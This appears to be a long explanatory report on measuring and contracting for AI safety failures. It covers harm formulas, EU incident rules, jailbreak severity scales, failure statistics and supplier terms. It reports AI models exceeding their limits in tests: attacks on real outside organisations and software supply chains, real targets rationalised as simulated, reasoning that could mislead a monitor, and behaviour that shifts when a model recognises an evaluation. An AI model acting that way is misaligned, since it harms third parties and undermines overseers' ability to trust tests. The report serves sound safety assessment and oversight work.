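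Measuring the scale of a failure can depend on old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the search had missed a batch. That batch contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

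### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula puts the two failures on the same footing:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × chance of harm given failure × severity

Exposure is how often people use the system. For failure A, 1,000,000 consultations × 0.002 × 0.01 gives 20 serious injuries. Severity weights then convert different kinds of injury into a common unit, which allows a comparison between 20 broken hips and 200 rashes. Somebody has to choose these weights, because the formula does not supply them. For failure B, the chance of direct harm is zero, so the result is zero.

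The formula can also be used to compare remedies that reduce harm without improving the model. If doctors check the answers and catch nine in ten of the unsafe ones, the expected injuries fall from 20 to two. If the hospitals instead limit the assistant to 50,000 consultations, they should expect one injury.

The formula leaves out several things that ought to affect a decision about a safety failure, including near misses. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before the patient swallows it, the formula records no harm. But 20 injuries and 200 near misses are more worrying than 20 injuries alone, because the near misses show how often patients' safety depended on a nurse paying attention.

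Averages are also a poor measure of rare disasters. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that seriously injures 100,000 people, the expected harm is ten serious injuries. That is half the harm of failure A, but I doubt many regulators would treat the risk as half as serious.

A record without disasters also gives limited assurance. Even if every use is independent, a million uses without a disaster only rule out a disaster rate above about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes one claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low and a separate claim about catastrophic harm.

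Breaches of reporting duties can score zero too. If the supplier learns of the unsafe answers in March and stays silent until June, the formula counts any extra injuries in those months but not the silence itself. If by luck nobody is injured in that time, the supplier scores no worse than one that reported the fault at once.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act uses a threshold instead of a formula. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

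- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition does not depend on the share of the service affected. Each of failure A's 20 injuries would probably qualify, even though 99.8 per cent of the answers were safe. A doctor usually stands between the assistant and the patient, but the definition includes harm caused "indirectly", so the supplier can't escape it merely by pointing out that the doctor signed the prescription.

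Failure B probably falls outside the definition. A lawyer could argue that logging duties protect fundamental rights, since logs help an injured patient prove what happened, but that reads the third item quite broadly. Near misses also fall outside the definition, whereas the EU's Medical Device Regulation has a wider one that includes incidents that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health. If the assistant counts as a medical device, as software that warns about drug interactions quite likely does, the nurse's lucky catch could be a serious incident under one EU law but not the other.

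### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

The EU definition mostly covers harm that has already happened. A developer that discovers a weakness in its safeguards needs to judge how dangerous it is before anyone exploits it. Anthropic has proposed a scale for one such weakness, jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It proposed the scale after its Claude Fable 5 model was suspended in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak. The scale covers only cybersecurity.

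According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its cybersecurity programme, Glasswing. (Amazon's researchers reportedly found the jailbreak that led to the suspension.) Anthropic announced the four criteria on 30 June and later published an early draft with more detail. The table combines the draft with the announcement, which is quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

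| Axis | What it scores | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
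| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Jailbreaks vary in breadth. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. "Do Anything Now", a prompt that worked on early versions of ChatGPT, was universal. The narrowest jailbreaks expose only one flaw in one program.

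An assessor adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level given by the total but may not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique reveals a severe unknown flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix.

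The level is meant to help developers and governments describe a risk in the same terms, and could help them decide how urgently to respond. But a draft scale has no legal force, so a "critical" rating does not oblige a government to restrict a model or entitle a customer to end its contract. A customer that wants a rating to trigger a remedy has to write that into the contract, perhaps with a fix required within 30 days at CJS-2 and suspension at CJS-4.

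In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released its own version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's, though it scores each axis from zero to three. A zero means that a developer should still deal with the jailbreak, but through ordinary policies and security practices. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

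### What critics say about the scale

Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber points out that the US cybersecurity agency has replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a method that takes more context into account, because a severity score alone does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach it.

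Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft takes a similar view and thinks people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. This seems right for the hospitals. A jailbreak that makes the assistant write malware is a small problem on a ward where the assistant can't run code or send messages. One that makes it reveal patients' notes is a serious problem even if the technique is clumsy. The hospitals can still use a general score to decide which jailbreaks to look at first.

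Another question is who should do the scoring. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will struggle to gain credibility. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to own it, a software security organisation that is developing its own AI scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is blunter about Anthropic's ambitions, although it agrees with the company that the reported jailbreak was minor at most.

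Another problem with adding the scores is that a jailbreak that offers a small gain but is broad, easy and public could outrank one that gives expert-level help with a single devastating attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. Anthropic lets assessors raise a level, which addresses this problem only if they choose to do so.

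### Dangerous compared with what?

The most important dispute is whether to measure a failure by its absolute danger or only by what it adds to the tools people already have. Anthropic chose the second approach and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

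A good argument for this approach is that blocking one model does little to stop attackers who can already get the same help elsewhere, and it may take a useful tool away from defenders. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could reproduce what the reported Fable 5 jailbreak had done. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails, a service that attackers can already buy.

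A moving baseline can excuse every developer at once. If ten developers release models that can all help with the same attack, each can say that its model adds nothing, even though the attack was much harder before any of the models were released. The weakest safeguards on the market may then set the standard for the rest. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from a security research nonprofit, put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. It would be odd for a failure in either of these stronger models to count for less because the other two were so cheap to break.

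The rival score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rises when many companies' models will help with an attack, whereas that can reduce the capability gain on Anthropic's scale to zero. The 0DIN score gives 25 per cent of its weight to the share of AI vendors a technique affects, 15 per cent to the share of models, and 30 per cent each to how many subjects the technique can be adapted to and how good the output is. In the worked example, a technique that affects three vendors out of five and seven models out of ten, adapts to two subjects out of three and has 80 per cent output quality scores 6.95 out of 10. The calculation does not take into account what attackers could already do.

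Someone also has to decide what counts as already available. A tool that only experts can operate is not available in practice to a teenager. Anthropic's capability axis gives most weight to help for experts, so a jailbreak that only lets thousands of beginners carry out an old attack could score low, though the total harm might be large. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and the Forum's new framework has adopted a moving baseline without really settling it.

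The right baseline probably depends on the decision. Suppose that doctors working without the assistant would have made 3,000 unsafe decisions in the same million consultations, and injured 30 patients. Compared with that, the assistant prevented ten injuries even with failure A, which is a strong reason not to switch it off hastily. But if the supplier promised no more than 500 unsafe answers, the assistant gave four times that many, and the doctors' error rate does not excuse the supplier.

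For a safety duty that lasts several years, the parties could fix the baseline at the tools available on the day they sign. A jailbreak would then not become less serious just because a competitor later released a model with weak safeguards. The parties would need to update the baseline from time to time, or by the third year a jailbreak would count as an emergency even if it only unlocked abilities that every free model has.

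## How can the likelihood of another failure be estimated?

A supplier's record gives only a rough estimate, because a staged contract has few stages and each produces a single pass or fail. What the customer already knew about the supplier can easily matter more than that record. Tests after a fix can provide far more data, but the data is useful only if the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange with AI.

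If the hospital's contract had eight stages and the supplier had failed one of the first four, how likely would it be to fail at least one of the remaining four?

One failure in four stages is weak evidence of a supplier's long-run failure rate. A supplier that fails 5 per cent of its stages in the long run would fail exactly one of its first four about 17 per cent of the time. One that fails 60 per cent would do so about 15 per cent of the time, so the record barely distinguishes the two. If the rate is assumed to be one in four, the chance of passing all four remaining stages is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, which leaves a 68 per cent chance of another failure.

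Statisticians start with a prior, a distribution of plausible failure rates based on what the customer knew before the contract began. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution. Each failure adds one to a, each pass adds one to b, and the chance of passing the next stage is b ÷ (a + b), using the updated values.

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. After one failure and three passes it becomes Beta(2, 4). The chance of passing the next stage is 4/6, and each further pass would raise the chance of the one after it, so the chance of four passes in a row is:

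4/6 × 5/7 × 6/8 × 7/9 = 0.28

That leaves a 72 per cent chance of at least one more failure. Now suppose that similar suppliers fail about one stage in ten. Beta(1, 9) has that expected rate, and the same record turns it into Beta(2, 12):

12/14 × 13/15 × 14/16 × 15/17 = 0.57

The chance of another failure is now 43 per cent. Beta(10, 90) has the same mean failure rate as Beta(1, 9), one in ten, but represents ten times as much experience, so a single bad stage hardly changes the estimate.

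| Prior | Expected failure rate before the contract | Expected rate after one failure in four | Chance of another failure in the next four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33% | 72% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 14% | 43% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 11% | 36% |

The supplier's record is the same in every row, so the estimate depends heavily on earlier evidence about the supplier. Using the uniform prior means assuming, before any work starts, that the supplier will fail half its stages, so it is not a neutral choice. A hospital that believed this would not have signed. The supplier will offer flattering figures from other customers, and the hospital should ask which customers it left out. The later stages may also be harder than the earlier ones, since the assistant is used with more patients and fewer checks.

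In Maple Flock, about one load in 21 was bad and some 45 were still to come. By the same arithmetic, the chance of at least one more bad load was about 90 per cent under the uniform prior and 84 per cent under Beta(1, 9). The court, however, thought repetition unlikely, which makes sense only if it believed that the bad load had a one-off cause. Another failure of some sort is nearly always likely in a long contract, so it is more useful to estimate how many failures there will be and how serious they will be.

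### Testing after a fix

If the supplier says it has fixed a fault, the hospital can ask for repeated trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A system that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n trials without a failure. Setting this chance equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

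After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, which still allows 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show this.

In the earlier example of a group of hospitals, 0.2 per cent of the assistant's answers were unsafe. If the supplier had fixed nothing, the assistant would still have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 random trials without a failure. If the supplier could secretly repeat the exercise and report the best of three attempts, that chance would rise to about 91 per cent. The hospitals would need 1,500 trials without a failure just to show that the rate was no higher than before, and they would need to know about every attempt.

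Testing takes far fewer trials when the cause is known. If all the unsafe answers concerned one blood thinner, where the rate was 20 per cent, fifteen clean trials on that drug are enough to suggest an improvement. Three hundred would put the upper bound on the rate at 1 per cent, or 100 unsafe answers in that drug's 10,000 consultations, compared with 2,000 at the original rate. These trials would not test the answers about other drugs, however, and a change that fixes the answers about one drug may make those about another worse.

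### Failures that are not independent

The 3/n rule needs independent trials, which are hard to get from AI systems because every copy of a model has the same defects. If six wards each used an unrelated assistant with a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, the chance that all six were faulty would be one in a million. If all six used the same model, it would be 10 per cent. The expected number of wards with a faulty assistant is 0.6 in both cases, so the difference does not show up in the average.

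Repeated runs of one test also tend to produce similar results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, but treating them as 19 independent failures would overstate the evidence, because several came from the same run and 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The ten runs also shared a single task, so they are a poor guide to how often the models would act this way in other work.

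A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r measures how similar the outcomes of those runs are, from zero to one. Running 100 scenarios five times each gives 500 trials. If r is zero and no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent. If r is 0.5, the 500 trials count as about 167 and the bound rises to 1.8 per cent. If r is one, meaning that runs of the same scenario always end the same way, the bound is 3 per cent.

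Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 100 and a monitor misses one bad act in 100. If the two failures are independent, misbehaviour goes undetected in one task in 10,000. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5's written reasoning often gave invalid grounds for treating real people as simulated. It also notes that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident, because similar reasoning would have made the actions look justified. When one flaw causes both failures, the combined rate could be much closer to one in 100.

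Users' behaviour changes too. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and if a safeguard fails once in 1,000 varied attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting past it at least once. They can then share the prompt that worked, after which the old failure rate no longer applies. Doctors may read the assistant's letters less carefully after several good months.

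### Repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of the better attempts to estimate how often a known type of failure would recur. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) bases the test on earlier incidents at several organisations. The researchers generated 100 simulated scenarios and ran each one five times. The model had to solve a difficult security exercise with listed targets, after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers were checking whether the model would go beyond the exercise and try to insert malicious code into software that outsiders maintain. Another AI model simulated the computers and people involved, so the attacks could not reach any real system.

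According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. (AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios.)

The 29.2 per cent rate is not a forecast for ordinary customers, because the researchers chose situations likely to provoke the behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking. But some runs reached their time limit before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate in the same scenarios. The comparison between models is more useful than the rate itself, since Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol under similar conditions.

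Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, sometimes as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the result but still consider the behaviour concerning. In some runs Astra attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the simulation errors it reported also did not exist. For example, it rejected a 64-character string as fake for having 63 characters.

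The researchers then tested a simple fix on the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks from Astra in early testing. They added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. That is a large improvement, but four failures in 49 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 20 per cent. The range is probably wider because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

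In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in most work and worse in a hard security exercise with an open internet connection. A customer should give more weight to whichever test is more like its own use, so a hospital drafting discharge letters should give less weight to the security exercise. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

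When AISI reported on eight models in November, the rates varied widely between versions. Järviniemi and colleagues put GPT-5.5 at zero, Sol at 7 per cent and Astra at 32 per cent. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. A supplier that replaces the model under its assistant therefore can't rely on test results from the old one, because the new model's rate could be much higher or lower.

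An attack rate of zero is more reassuring for some models than for others, depending on why they did not attack. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about the attack being harmful or outside the task. A model that stops because it is stuck may not stop once it is more capable, which could partly explain why the attack rate rose in OpenAI's later models.

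### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

If a model behaves differently in tests, even thousands of trials without a failure may not reveal how it will behave in use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 test transcripts and real conversations, and asked questions to find out whether they could tell the two apart. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each main developer's newer models did better than its older ones.

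A model might behave better in a test because it has recognised that its behaviour is being tested, or worse because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation matters. Disregard for simulated consequences may partly explain Astra's high rate, and recognition of the test may partly explain the low rates for Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that better alignment caused the fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing.

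A model that recognises a test may not act on it, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating that they are being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Such refusals could cause problems for staged duties, since a supplier might arrange the required test on time and still get no usable result.

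Nobody has settled how much evaluation awareness distorts safety tests. Much of the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, so it is weak grounds for assuming that a hospital assistant hides its mistakes during audits. Still, it seems reasonable to check a clean test result against logs from real use, and to trust the logs more if they disagree.

### Which facts should change the estimate?

A fact about a failure should change the estimate only if it would be more or less common among suppliers that have fixed the problem than among those that have not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier that has fixed the cause fails 5 per cent of later stages, while one that has not fails 40 per cent. If the hospital thinks the supplier is equally likely to have fixed the cause or not, the chance of at least one more failure in the next four stages is about 53 per cent.

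Suppose the system now passes a test. If outsiders designed the test, perhaps 90 per cent of fixed systems and 20 per cent of unfixed ones would pass. The hospital should then be about 82 per cent confident in the fix, and the chance of another failure falls to 31 per cent. If the supplier designed the test, perhaps 95 per cent of fixed systems and 80 per cent of unfixed ones would pass. The chance of another failure then falls only to 50 per cent, so a pass on the supplier's own test provides very little evidence that the fix worked.

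Finding the cause of a failure lowers the estimated likelihood of another when the explanation gives others something to check. A retest, like the one on Claude Fable 5's classifier (a filter for dangerous requests), can then concentrate on the known fault. A late audit cannot be rerun 300 times, so the reason for the delay matters even more. If the cause remains unknown, the hospital has little reason to think that the next stage will be different. A plausible explanation is not always enough. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours completing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they describe their evidence as fairly indirect because they lack details of the training. However, a fix does not have to wait for a full explanation of the model. Properly cutting off internet access would have stopped the attacks on outsiders whatever the cause.

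Repeated similar incidents raise the estimate, especially after a claimed fix. In the example with invented numbers, one more failure in the next stage would cut the hospital's confidence in the fix from 82 per cent to 36 per cent. A run of related incidents, like OpenAI's in 2026, is therefore more worrying than the same number of unrelated ones. Replacing the supplier may not reduce the risk much when several developers' models have the same problem, as six of the eight models in AISI's November report did to some degree.

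Prompt disclosure is good evidence that an organisation is honest, but weaker evidence that it has fixed the problem. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it and then published a report, which gives outsiders a reason to trust its account but does not make the models safer. Disclosure also makes an honest organisation's record look worse than a silent rival's, so a customer that only counts reported incidents may choose the wrong supplier.

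Concealment does more damage because it also casts doubt on the passes. Suppose the supplier in the eight-stage contract hid its failure for two months, and only its own staff had checked two of its three passes. If the hospital disregards those two passes, the chance of another failure rises only slightly under the favourable prior, from 43 to 48 per cent. But the hospital probably chose that prior because it believed what the supplier told it about other customers. If it stops believing that too and returns to the uniform prior, the chance is 86 per cent.

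## What do AI contracts and model licences allow each side to do?

Large AI companies' standard terms let them quickly cut off a customer that misuses a model, but a customer worried about the company's safety failures can do little except leave. A hospital that wants a fair way to deal with a late audit therefore has to negotiate its own terms. Developers of freely downloadable models also have wide rights under their licences, but little power to enforce them. Government buyers have stronger powers, and in 2026 the Pentagon used some of them against Anthropic in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude.

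### Three sets of standard terms

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the June update of the customer agreement from Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026), and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier may suspend if | It reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, a breach of its usage rules, a legal bar or a large rise in its costs, or if one of its own vendors cuts it off | The law requires it, the customer breaks the agreement or policies, or someone's use of the service creates a security risk or a credible risk of harm | The customer's use poses a security risk or could create liability, or the customer is in material breach, behind on payment or insolvent |
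| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, not necessarily in advance | Reasonable efforts to give notice first, with exceptions | Suspension takes effect as soon as AWS gives notice |
| Ending without a reason | Customer at any time; Anthropic with 30 days' notice | No general right for either side | Customer at any time; AWS with 30 days' notice |
| Ending for material breach | Either side, after 30 days to cure | Either side, after 30 days to cure | Either side, after 30 days to cure |
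| Faster exits for the supplier | At once, if the law prohibits the service | On notice, if it cannot practicably resolve a claim that the service infringes someone's rights | At once, if a ground for suspension is beyond remedy or has lasted 30 days, a technology partner drops out, or a government body asks |
| Customer exits tied to the supplier's conduct, apart from material breach | None | Five business days to react if an update materially reduces functions or weakens security | None |

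OpenAI introduced a newer version of the agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms. The text ConductAtlas quotes keeps the five-day window for reduced functions. The service's machine-written summary lists three grounds for suspension, much like the old ones: a legal requirement, a broken rule, or a need to prevent harm.

Only the suppliers have a right to suspend. Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken its usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. Both sides can end the contract for a material breach, but a customer can use this right only if the supplier has broken a promise. Anthropic and AWS both supply their services "as is". Anthropic also does not promise that its models' answers are accurate, and it leaves the customer to decide whether they need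 human review. If the model behind the hospital's assistant began to invent drug interactions, the assistant's supplier might struggle to name a term that Anthropic had broken.

OpenAI's terms give a customer somewhat more recourse. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, so a customer could base a claim on a safety feature described there. OpenAI also promised to follow a published list of security measures. If it materially weakened them, the customer could end the agreement within five business days of the update. That period did not depend on notice, so a customer could lose the right before learning of the change.

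A customer of Anthropic or AWS can leave without having to prove that a breach went to the root of the contract, and without the risk that a court will later decide it left wrongly. But it gets no compensation by leaving, and even a successful claim is capped at 12 months' fees. Anthropic's terms also exclude the cost of buying a substitute. An OpenAI customer that has agreed to a minimum spend is in a worse position, because the May 2025 terms made the unpaid part due immediately unless the customer ended the agreement for cause. Whether a safety failure counted as a material breach could therefore determine whether the customer owed a large sum.

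Suppliers have a reasonable case for wide powers to suspend. A customer's misuse can hurt outsiders within minutes, and a company with many thousands of customers can't check how each of them uses its model. The same argument does not explain why the standard terms give customers no general right to hear about a dangerous fault that the supplier has discovered, since the supplier usually knows far more about its model than they do. (Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which may be better in this respect.)

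Suppliers already use graded remedies against customers. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI would ask a customer to suspend an individual offending user before suspending that user itself, and would try to keep any emergency suspension narrow. AWS gives a customer two business days to remove prohibited content, after which AWS may disable the content or, if it can't, suspend the service. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* warns that "recurring or severe abuse" may lead to suspension or termination, which is close to Lord Hewart's two factors. One version of Google's cloud terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, also let Google skip the 30-day cure period if it reasonably judged a customer's breach to be incurable, but gave customers no matching right. Nothing technical prevents a contract from applying the same grades to the supplier.

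### Licences for models that anyone can download

These powers depend on the supplier controlling the servers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can rely only on the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, lets Meta end it if a user breaches any term, including the acceptable use policy, without allowing time to fix the breach. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Stability AI's community licence, which covers its image generators, has nearly identical wording.

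Neither licence ends automatically when a user breaks a safety rule, so someone who uses the model to harass people keeps the licence until the company finds out and acts. Both licences do end automatically if the user sues the company, claiming that the model infringes the user's intellectual property. Stability AI's also ends automatically when the user's business passes $1 million in annual revenue. These automatic triggers protect the developer's financial and legal interests.

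The Responsible AI Licences are a family of licences that include lists of forbidden uses. The version that covered the first Stable Diffusion image model requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same list on the next person. It describes its copyright permission as irrevocable but also as subject to the licence's terms, so the effect of a breach is open to dispute. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, although a developer normally has no way to do this once someone has downloaded the model.

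Older open-source licences handle small lapses better. Under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a violation ends the user's rights automatically, but a first-time offender who fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice gets them back permanently. This rule would suit a company that forgot to pass on a list of forbidden uses, but it would be too lenient for one that had already used the AI model to run a fraud.

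Ending a licence mainly affects people with something to lose. If Meta ended the licence of a hospital that ran Llama on its own machines, the hospital would probably delete the model, because it has lawyers, insurers and a reputation. A criminal who downloaded the weights under a false name would ignore the termination, and other people's copies would keep working. The developer can ask websites to take copies down, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect anyone who already has it.

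Copyright may not protect weights, because a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author. If it does not, the developer may be able to enforce the licence only as a contract against people who agreed to it, which may exclude somebody who got the file from a friend.

### When a broken licence term becomes infringement

Even if copyright protects the weights, a developer claiming infringement has to show that the user broke a condition of the licence and not merely a promise (a "covenant" to American lawyers). An infringement claim gives the developer stronger remedies than a contract claim and a better chance of a court order against further copying.

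Jacobsen v Katzer (2008) concerned software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's free project let anyone copy and change its files "provided that" they kept the credits and described their changes. A company run by Matthew Katzer used the files in a commercial product without doing so. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that "provided that" created conditions, so Katzer's copying could infringe copyright. When the case returned to the trial judge, he still refused a preliminary order to stop the copying because Jacobsen had not shown enough actual harm.

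MDY v Blizzard (2010) went the other way on a ban that looks more like a safety rule. Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft prohibited bots, and MDY sold a program called Glider that played the game automatically. The Ninth Circuit treated the ban as a covenant. A player who used Glider broke a contract, but did not infringe copyright, because infringement has to involve one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work. The court was worried that software companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement just by forbidding it. (MDY still lost part of a separate claim about evading Blizzard's bot detector.)

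A licence term that forbids using the model for unlawful surveillance resembles the ban on bots, while one that requires users to name the original model on every copy they distribute resembles Jacobsen's credits. A developer could therefore have a stronger copyright claim against a user who omits the credit than against one who uses the model dangerously. Developers can narrow the gap by tying the safety duty to copying, as in "you may distribute a modified copy only if the safety filter remains in place". A user who removed the filter and shared the result would then be distributing the model without permission. This wording does not help with a user who removes the filter and keeps the result private.

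### Clauses for duties performed in stages

Drafters can start from two public sets of clauses. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers, published sample AI clauses in 2024. The EU's model clauses for AI procurement, which a network of public buyers updated in 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version covers risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, corrective action and audits. It leaves out acceptance, payment, delivery dates and liability because it is designed as an annex to a larger contract. A buyer that adopts it gets a clear description of the supplier's duties, but still has to decide what happens when the supplier misses one.

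For the hospital, a short clause might read:

> (1) The Supplier must complete each safety milestone in Schedule A by its date. A milestone is complete when the work passes the test in Schedule A. The Hospital must accept or refuse the work, with reasons, within ten days of receiving it. (2) A failure is minor if it could not contribute to an injury. It is serious if it could, or if it leaves the Hospital unable to tell. It is critical if it causes or is likely to cause death or serious injury, or if the Supplier knowingly conceals it. (3) After written notice, the Supplier has 30 days to cure a minor failure and 14 days to cure a serious one. Until the Supplier cures a serious or critical failure, the Hospital may restrict or suspend the affected stage and withhold payment for it. (4) The Hospital may end the affected stage or the whole contract by written notice if a failure is critical,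 if the Supplier does not cure a serious failure in time, or if three failures from the same cause occur within 12 months, whether or not the Supplier cured them. Minor failures that the Supplier reports within two days do not count towards the three. (5) On five days' notice, the Hospital or an independent auditor may inspect the Supplier's safety tests, logs and incident records. (6) After the contract ends, the Supplier must hand over the logs, keep the service running for up to 90 days if the Hospital asks and it is safe, and report for two years any error it discovers in earlier outputs.

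Paragraph 1 is meant to prevent arguments about whether work is late or merely unfinished. For the audit of the drug warnings, Schedule A would name the auditor and list the drugs, the number of test cases and the pass mark, perhaps no more than two missed interactions in 1,000. Without the pass mark, a supplier could deliver a report on 30 June showing many missed interactions and still claim it had met its duty. The ten-day limit protects the supplier, because a hospital short of money might otherwise leave the report unread to delay a payment.

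The severity levels deal with scale. They count a missing audit as serious, because without it the hospital can't tell whether the warnings are safe. Many computing contracts would rank it last, because they rank faults by how much of the service is down, and everything still works without the audit. The supplier could object that "could contribute to an injury" covers almost anything in a hospital. A list of examples in the schedule would help, but the parties would still argue over borderline cases.

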